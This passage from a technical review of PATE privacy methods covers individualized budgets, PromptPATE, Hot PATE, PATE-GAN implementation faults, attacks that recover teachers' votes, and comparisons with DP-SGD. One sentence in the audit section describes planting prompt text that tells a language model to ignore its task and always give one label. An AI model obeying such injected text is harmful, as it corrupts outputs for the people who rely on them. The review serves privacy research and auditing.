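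The improvement in accuracy would probably be smaller in a full PATE system. Mühl and colleagues left out semi-supervised learning to isolate the effect of the budgets, so their students depended heavily on the number of labels. In the 2017 experiments, which used semi-supervised learning, extra MNIST labels barely improved accuracy.

Weighting suits a group of hospitals that each train their own teacher, because no hospital has to share its records. But if a teacher's patients have chosen different privacy budgets, its weight must be set by the smallest one. Upsampling can give every record its own budget, but it requires holding all the data in one place and training more teachers.

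#### Unequal budgets can bias the student

People's privacy preferences may correlate with what the model predicts. To test the effect of this, Mühl and colleagues gave higher budgets only to people in the Adult dataset who earned more than $50,000, about a quarter of the total. They used upsampling because weighting would have left most teachers with data from only one income group.

With equal budgets, the student classified 98.01% of the lower earners correctly but only 24.78% of the higher earners. Giving all the higher earners a budget of log 16 changed these figures to 73.82% and 83.59%, because copying their records made the teachers much more likely to predict a high income. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy fell from about 80% to about 76%. A smaller difference in budgets could raise overall accuracy slightly, so unequal budgets can correct an imbalance as well as create one.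 Mühl and colleagues recommend checking the finished model for bias and reducing the budgets of groups with too much influence.

They also set conditions for consent. The data holder should find out what level of privacy people want, explain the risks without nudging them to give up protection, and tell them enough about differential privacy to make an informed decision. People should choose between levels such as "high", "average" and "low", because few can judge what a particular epsilon means. A regulator or ethics committee would set the epsilon for each level. Even the lowest level should give meaningful protection.

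### Prompts as teachers

A large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, but those examples can leak. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) put one private example in the prompt of a small GPT-3 model and tried to tell that example apart from 50 others by the model's confidence in the correct answers. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics, their attack scored an average of 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

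Their defence, PromptPATE, uses 200 prompts as the teachers, each usually containing one private example. The teachers label up to 500 public texts through Confident-GNMax. The student is also a prompt, built from one of the labelled public texts. Duan and colleagues chose the text that gave the best accuracy on the other labelled public texts, so the choice used no further private data.

The experiments covered four classification tasks, with public texts from either the same source as the private texts or a different one. All epsilon values are for δ = 10⁻⁶.

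| Private dataset | No example | Same source: accuracy (ε) | Different source: accuracy (ε) | Best private example, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 76.3% | 88.8% (0.178) | 87.2% (0.187) | 93.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 62.0% | 71.7% (0.248) | 67.9% (0.258) | 78.2% |
| TREC (question types) | 40.7% | 52.8% (0.281) | 50.9% (0.293) | 58.7% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia topics) | 44.2% | 80.3% (0.194) | 74.6% (0.203) | 85.6% |

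With a larger GPT-3 model, accuracy on SST-2 rose to 92.3% at ε = 0.147 with public texts from the same source, and 92.7% at ε = 0.154 with texts from another. (The abstract pairs 92.7% with 0.147.)

These epsilons are far lower than those for image models. The teachers are the same language model with different prompts, so they agree on most texts, and about 100 labels are enough to find a good student prompt. But for tasks this simple, a developer could label 100 public film reviews by hand without any privacy loss, and the experiments don't include this comparison. PromptPATE would be more useful where the correct labels depend on knowledge found only in the private records. Its guarantee covers only what the student reveals, and the company that runs the language model still receives every teacher's prompt.

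### Voting on open-ended text

Teachers are less likely to agree on how to continue a sentence than on the one correct label for a film review, because a sentence can continue in many good ways. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. If 500 teachers each draw independently from 100 equally good tokens, each token gets about five votes, and noise large enough to hide one teacher's vote will often decide the winner. Making the teachers less varied would increase agreement, but it would also produce duller text that leaves out uncommon patterns in the data.

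Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, a paper they have since revised, solve this by making the teachers share their random numbers. For each token j, the data holder draws one number u_j from an exponential distribution. Every teacher i then votes for the token with the largest value of

p_j(i) / u_j

where p_j(i) is the probability that teacher i gives to token j. Each teacher still picks each token with the probability it would have had anyway. But teachers with identical distributions now always pick the same token, and teachers with similar ones usually do. The privacy analysis does not change, because Jane's record still affects only one teacher and therefore one vote.

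Shared randomness also separates common knowledge from private details. Suppose all 500 teachers have the same distribution and give a certain token a probability of 1%. The token gets about five votes each time if the teachers draw independently, but with shared draws it gets all 500 votes about once in a hundred attempts and none otherwise. A token that only five teachers can produce, such as part of a patient's name, gets at most five votes either way.

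Cohen and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement. If at least τ teachers give a token a probability of q or more, the combined output must include it with probability at least β · q · c/n, where c is the number of such teachers and n is the total. No token's probability in the output may also exceed γ times its average across the teachers. They prove that shared draws can meet this requirement with β = 0.17 while releasing only tokens that have at least τ/2 votes.

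In one experiment, 512 teachers wrote new instructions using Llama 3.1 8B, and each teacher's prompt contained ten instructions from the Dolly dataset. When a token needed half of the votes to count, shared draws could produce a variety of first tokens, while independent draws could produce only one. Partway through a question about the meaning of a word, independent draws produced no token once the threshold rose above 17% of the teachers.

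Another experiment used 10,000 prompts about an imaginary planet. Each prompt listed the same 100 edible numbers, plus one private number, and asked for an example of an edible number. With shared draws, 20% of the votes went to numbers with at least 2,000 votes each, but with independent draws, that minimum had to be lowered to 250 to reach the same share.

Cohen and colleagues use these thresholds as a stand-in for privacy loss and do not report a total epsilon for a finished text. That total matters because every token needs its own vote, so a 100-token record needs 100 votes. Doubling the number of teachers allows twice the noise, which cuts the data-independent privacy loss per vote to a quarter. Prompts take so little compute that thousands of teachers are practical if there are enough private data. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities or control of its random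 draws. Without either, the data holder has to estimate the probabilities by running each prompt many times.

### Replacing differential privacy with PAC privacy

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes two other systems, which have no student and answer users directly from a private ensemble. SubMix mixes the ensemble's predictions with those of a public model, and relies more on the ensemble when its members agree. PMixED moves each private model's predictions towards the public model's until they are within a set distance, and then averages them. PMixED has to spread a fixed privacy budget over all the tokens it will ever produce, so the more tokens it has to produce, the closer its text must be to the public model's.

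Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system, published in September 2026, replaces differential privacy with PAC privacy, which limits how much the output reveals about a secret, measured as mutual information. PAC privacy assumes that the secret was drawn at random in a known way, so its guarantee does not cover every possible dataset.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system hides which half of a collection of records it uses. They made 128 overlapping selections from 2,064 records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 small on each selection. One model, chosen at random, is the real one. All the models vote on each token, and the system adds noise to the real model's vote according to how much the models disagree. When they all agree, seeing the token doesn't help anyone identify the real model, so the system adds no noise. The models also share their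 random draws, using a formula mathematically equivalent to the one in Hot PATE.

If each token may reveal at most b units of information, T tokens reveal at most bT, and an attacker can guess whether a record was in the chosen half with a success rate of at most

1/2 + √(bT/2)

At b = 2⁻³², this limit is 51.08% after a million tokens. With this setting, the system kept 74% of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement in next-word accuracy when each model voted for its most likely token, and 84% when the models drew tokens at random. All 128 models agreed on the most likely token about 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was often wrong anyway, so heavy noise did little harm.

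Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their system with PMixED, with both set to limit an attacker's success to 73.11%, which corresponds to ε of about 1. Their system kept 98% of its ensemble's noise-free accuracy gain for anything from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. They used their own version of PMixED, with at most 32 private models instead of the 80 in its original tests, and tested only one small language model on one dataset. PMixED's guarantee is also stronger at the same limit, because it does not depend on how the data holder selected the records.

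The more serious weakness is that the system can reveal the contents of a single record. In one test, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced the 64 models whose selections included a planted record to reproduce a token from it. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, the output no longer revealed whether the real model was one of those 64, but the planted token still appeared about half the time in either case. An attacker could therefore read Jane's secret without learning whether her record was in the chosen half. In PATE, a secret found only in Jane's record would reach one teacher and get one vote, so it would be very unlikely to appear.

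## Adoption, and what attacks and audits have found

For about a decade, researchers have extended PATE, attacked it and compared it with other methods. There is much less evidence that anyone uses it in a product.

### Who uses PATE

Google's open-source library TensorFlow Privacy includes code for the 2017 privacy analysis in its research folder. Papernot and colleagues also released the teachers' votes from their MNIST and SVHN experiments, so others can test voting rules without training 250 models. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy tools, has taught PATE in an online course and included PATE's privacy analysis in the PySyft library.

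CaPC (Confidential and Private Collaborative learning), which Christopher Choquette-Choo, Papernot and others presented in 2021, adapts PATE for organisations that can't pool their data. Each organisation trains a teacher on its own records. For example, a hospital that wants a second opinion on a scan can submit it in encrypted form, so the other hospitals don't see it. Their models vote, and a cryptographic protocol adds the noise and returns only the winning label, not the individual votes.

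PATE-GAN, which generates synthetic data, has probably reached more users. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports that two libraries that include it, synthcity and SmartNoise, each averaged more than 4,500 downloads a month. Both libraries also offer other methods, so these figures don't show how many people use PATE-GAN.

None of this confirms that a company, hospital or public body has released a PATE student or runs a service on PATE teachers. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and described PATE as one of the main methods. Its tables list 29 studies that used DP-SGD and none that used PATE, but for other methods they record only the type of noise, so some of those studies may have used PATE. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and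 colleagues, 2024) cites Google's Gboard keyboard as an example of differentially private models in production, but Gboard uses noisy training rather than PATE.

### PATE-GAN's faulty implementations

PATE-GAN, published in 2019, produces artificial records that should follow the same statistical patterns as the private ones. A generator makes the records, the teachers vote on whether each one looks real, and a student learns from the noisy votes. The generator learns to make records that the student classifies as real. Because the teachers label the generator's records, PATE-GAN needs no public data.

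Ganev and his co-authors tested six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by some or all of its inventors. They set ε = 1 and trained 2,000 models for each test, some with a target record and some without. They then used a classifier to predict, from the synthetic data alone, whether the record had been included. If the classifier is right more often than ε = 1 permits, the implementation violates its privacy guarantee.

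All six did, in both of the tests that Ganev and his co-authors ran. One test used an artificial dataset of four identical records and one outlier. The other used real medical records from a cervical cancer dataset and targeted a record chosen because it was unusually easy to detect, so typical patients were probably less exposed.

| Implementation | Main privacy faults |
|---|---|
| Original authors, 2019 | One model trains on all the data, with no teachers and no tracking of epsilon |
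| Original authors, 2021 | Every teacher gets the same part of the data, and the noise has the wrong scale |
| synthcity | Every teacher eventually sees all the data, and the software underestimates epsilon |
| Alan Turing Institute | One model trains on all the data, with no teachers and no tracking of epsilon |
| Borealis AI | The software reads the range of each column directly from the private data |
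| SmartNoise | No confirmed cause |

Most of these faults are programming errors rather than flaws in PATE's proof. The proof assumes that Jane's record can change only one vote, but in synthcity it could change all of them. At the setting used in the audit, the noise error in the 2021 version produced noise with a scale of 0.001 votes instead of 1,000. Reading column ranges from the data leaks information more subtly. If Jane is the oldest patient, her age sets the top of the age range.

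The Borealis AI and SmartNoise versions divide the data correctly. An error in both makes them overestimate epsilon, which should stop training early and protect privacy. Both still leak, and Ganev and colleagues suspect that the cause is PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis. That analysis uses PATE's data-dependent formula but omits the condition that q, the probability that noise changes the winning label, must be small enough for the formula to hold.

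In total, the audit found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. Ganev and colleagues reported them to the developers in June 2024, and by February 2025 none had been fixed.

They also couldn't reproduce PATE-GAN's published accuracy. On average, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost between 25% and 77% of their published advantage over guessing. For the 2019 version, the loss shrank from 25% to 3% when the software received the exact number of private records with each label. The published results may therefore have depended on private information that the epsilon calculation left out.

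### Recovering the votes from repeated answers

Even a correct implementation can reveal the teachers' votes, which users might expect it to hide. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, including Papernot, 2022) showed how to recover them from a service that answers queries directly.

The attacker submits the same query many times. The votes stay the same, but each answer gets fresh noise, so the winning label sometimes changes. The attacker also knows the noise level σ, which PATE does not keep secret. For GNMax, the probability that label k wins is

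Pr[k wins] = ∫ φ_k(a) · ∏ over i ≠ k of Φ_i(a) da

Here φ_k(a) is the probability density of label k's noisy count at a, and Φ_i(a) is the probability that label i's noisy count is below a. The attacker searches for the vote counts that best explain how often each label appeared. The answers depend only on the gaps between counts, so the attacker then shifts all the counts equally until they add up to the number of teachers.

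If 250 teachers split 150 to 100 between two labels and σ = 40, the runner-up wins about 19% of the time. An attacker who sees that frequency can calculate the 50-vote gap from it.

With σ = 40, the attack misplaced on average about 11% of the votes for MNIST, with a total privacy budget of 1.97, and 5% for SVHN, with a budget of 4.96. Adding more noise, by raising σ from 40 towards 100, generally made the attack more accurate. If all 250 teachers choose the same one of two labels, the other label wins about once in 200,000 answers at σ = 40, so the attacker learns little beyond the winner. At σ = 100, it wins about 4% of the time, which is often enough for the attacker to measure. Extremely strong noise no longer helps the attacker, because it makes every label about equally likely to win.

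#### What the votes reveal

Teachers tend to disagree about people from groups with few training records, because each teacher was trained on only a handful of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with 250 teachers predicting income on the Adult dataset, where about 1% of people have a PhD. They removed the education columns and guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed on the prediction. In a test group where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those flagged this way had one.

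That overstates the threat to an individual. At the dataset's true rate of 1%, the same method would be correct for only 3% of the people it flagged. Wang and colleagues warn that votes could also reveal race or gender, but did not test this. They expect better attacks to look for more distinctive voting patterns.

#### Why the guarantee still holds

PATE's guarantee protects people in the teachers' training data, but this attack exposes the person described in the query. Suppose Jane is in the private data and the attacker asks about Tom, who is not. Every repeated answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so Jane's record can still change the probability of any sequence of answers only as much as the total ε and δ allow. The guarantee does not apply to Tom, because his details were never in the training data.

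Wang and colleagues considered several defences:

- **Saving the first answer** and repeating it would stop the basic attack. But an attacker could make tiny changes to the query so that the system treats it as new, and a system such as CaPC can't recognise repeats if it keeps queries confidential.
- **A smaller privacy budget** would not reliably help, because the attack's accuracy has little to do with its cost in epsilon.
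- **A limit on the number of queries** would also restrict honest users, since the attack used up to 10,000 queries, which Wang and colleagues consider normal for training a student. The MNIST student of 2017 needed only 100, however, so a much lower limit would suit some tasks.
- **Teachers that work equally well for every group** would reveal less through their disagreements, but no known method achieves this reliably.

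The original design avoids the problem for its users, who query only the student.

### Measuring leakage from the training data

The privacy proof sets an upper limit on what PATE can reveal about its training data. An audit attacks the system to measure how much it actually reveals. Chadha and colleagues, again including Papernot, audited PATE, CaPC and PromptPATE.

The auditors simulated an attacker who compared the answers from two datasets that differed in one record. Each answer revealed so little that the audit needed about 100 million trials per query. Retraining the teachers that often was impossible, so for PATE and CaPC the auditors estimated how likely teachers were to choose each label and simulated the votes. They measured the leakage from each query in Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which let them add up the results across queries.

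In the tests with chosen queries, the attacker added a normal or mislabeled record to the private data and asked about that record repeatedly. In the tests with natural queries, the attacker could still plant a malicious record but could ask only about ordinary test examples, similar to the queries that supply a student's labels.

PATE leaked the least with both kinds of query, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE leaked the most. The difference comes from how easily one record can change a teacher's vote. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, so the attacker can't predict which other records will accompany the planted one, or whether the planted record will change the vote. In CaPC, each organisation's data are fixed, so the effect is more predictable. In PromptPATE, a teacher's prompt contains a single private example, so changing it can easily change the answer. With chosen queries,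 PromptPATE leaked nearly as much as is possible for those votes.

Natural queries leaked much less from all three systems. Teachers agree on many ordinary examples, and one bad record rarely changes a teacher's votes on many of them. PATE's measured leakage was negligible, but PromptPATE still leaked a significant amount because an attacker can plant text that tells the language model to ignore the task and always give the same label.

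These results are reassuring for PATE's original design, but a low measurement can also result from a weak attack. Chadha and colleagues tried planting records designed to change many votes at once, but these worked no better than simple mislabelled ones. The simulation also assumes that the teachers' votes are independent draws from the estimated probabilities.

The audit also showed that PATE's privacy analysis overestimates the privacy loss. For the votes they studied, Chadha and colleagues calculated the exact Rényi divergence, which was clearly smaller than the 2018 data-dependent bound. Turning this into a better guarantee would require checking every possible pair of neighbouring vote counts, which is impractical with their method. A proof that accounted for the random split might lower the bound further.

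### How PATE compares with DP-SGD

#### Accuracy

DP-SGD has improved greatly since PATE's early results. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects published results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method closest to PATE in its comparison is Private-kNN, which treats each private record as a teacher. The records most similar to the query vote with their own labels, so the data doesn't need to be split.

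| Method | Public data | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-kNN | Unlabelled part of CIFAR-10 | 2.92 | 70.8% |
| DP-SGD, tighter privacy accounting | None | 3 | 69.3% |
| DP-SGD, data augmentation | None | 8 | 81.4% |
| DP-SGD, modified network | None | 8 | 82.5% |
| DP-SGD, pre-trained model | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% |

At ε of about 3, the two approaches are level on accuracy, although only Private-kNN had public data. The much higher accuracy in the last row is largely due to pre-training on ImageNet, a huge public photo collection. PATE's teachers could also start from a pre-trained model, so this row doesn't show that DP-SGD is the better way to protect the private data. Published improvements to DP-SGD also need some caution, because Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the results of all 11 techniques they tested, but only seven fully delivered their claimed gains on new datasets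 or models.

A more direct comparison appears in *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023), which gave groups of people budgets of ε = 1, 2 and 3. On MNIST, individualized PATE reached about 97%, compared with 96% for a personalized form of DP-SGD. On SVHN, DP-SGD reached 74% to 75% and PATE only 63% to 66%. SVHN's house numbers are harder to read than MNIST's digits, so training each teacher on only a small part of the data reduces accuracy more. To make the comparison fairer, the experimenters pre-trained the DP-SGD model on PATE's public data. If they used the true labels, the DP-SGD model was trained with information that a PATE student never receives.

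#### Computing cost

DP-SGD has to limit each example's effect separately, which can make a pass through the data 10 to 30 times slower than in ordinary training. The survey by Bao and Bindschaedler also describes newer methods that remove most of this delay.

PATE uses ordinary training throughout. If 250 teachers each train on 1/250 of the data, together they process as many examples as one model trained on all of it for the same number of passes, and they can train in parallel. The data holder must also store all the teachers, run each public example through every teacher and train the student. Which method uses fewer resources therefore depends on the task and the software.

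#### Accuracy for rare groups

In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) cut the number of "8"s in MNIST to a tenth of the number of other digits. With 50 teachers, PATE classified the remaining "8"s correctly at least about twice as often as DP-SGD at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. They suggest that DP-SGD's noise drowns out the few examples of a rare class at every step, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise.

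Researchers who compared PATE with another method concluded that PATE treats rare groups much better, but their evidence comes almost entirely from MNIST. When they halved the number of "8"s in SVHN, both methods classified fewer than 5% of the "8"s correctly.

PATE's advantage also depends on the number of teachers, and the best result came with ten. With 250 teachers on MNIST, accuracy on "8"s fell to almost zero because each teacher had only about two "8"s to learn from. The extra teachers that make stronger privacy possible can therefore reduce accuracy on rare groups.

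A data holder can build fairness rules into either PATE or DP-SGD. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) introduced FairPATE and FairDP-SGD, which in most settings were the most accurate of the methods it compared. When the fairness limit was strict and the privacy budget large, FairPATE did better on UTKFace, a dataset of faces, than correcting the data before running PATE. Stricter fairness limits left more queries unanswered.

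### The problem of public data

DP-SGD can train on private data alone, but standard PATE also needs public examples for its student. Uniyal and colleagues point out that this requirement rules out PATE for some medical tasks. For example, if no hospital has released any patient notes, there are no public notes for the teachers to label.

Public data may still be sensitive. People who posted photographs online did not necessarily agree to their use in training a model, and PATE's guarantee does not cover those people. Public examples are most useful when they closely resemble the private ones, but Bao and Bindschaedler warn that the closer the resemblance, the more doubtful it is that the public data are harmless. Their warning is about pre-training for DP-SGD, but it applies equally to the public data used to train PATE's student.

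PATE's main experiments don't test this difficulty, because the "public" MNIST and SVHN images came from the same collections as the private ones, which is close to the best case. A hospital would probably have to use scans from other machines or other kinds of patients.

PATE's need for public data is less of an obstacle because the student needs no existing labels, and unlabelled data are much easier to find. The public data also don't always have to come from the same source as the private data. Using a different source lowered PromptPATE's accuracy by only a few points. But PromptPATE was tested on tasks that were simple for a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the loss could be much larger for medical scans.

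PATE-GAN avoids the need for public data by generating its own examples, but its faulty implementations make it a poor solution for now. DP-SGD can train models without public data, though its most accurate results also depend on such data.
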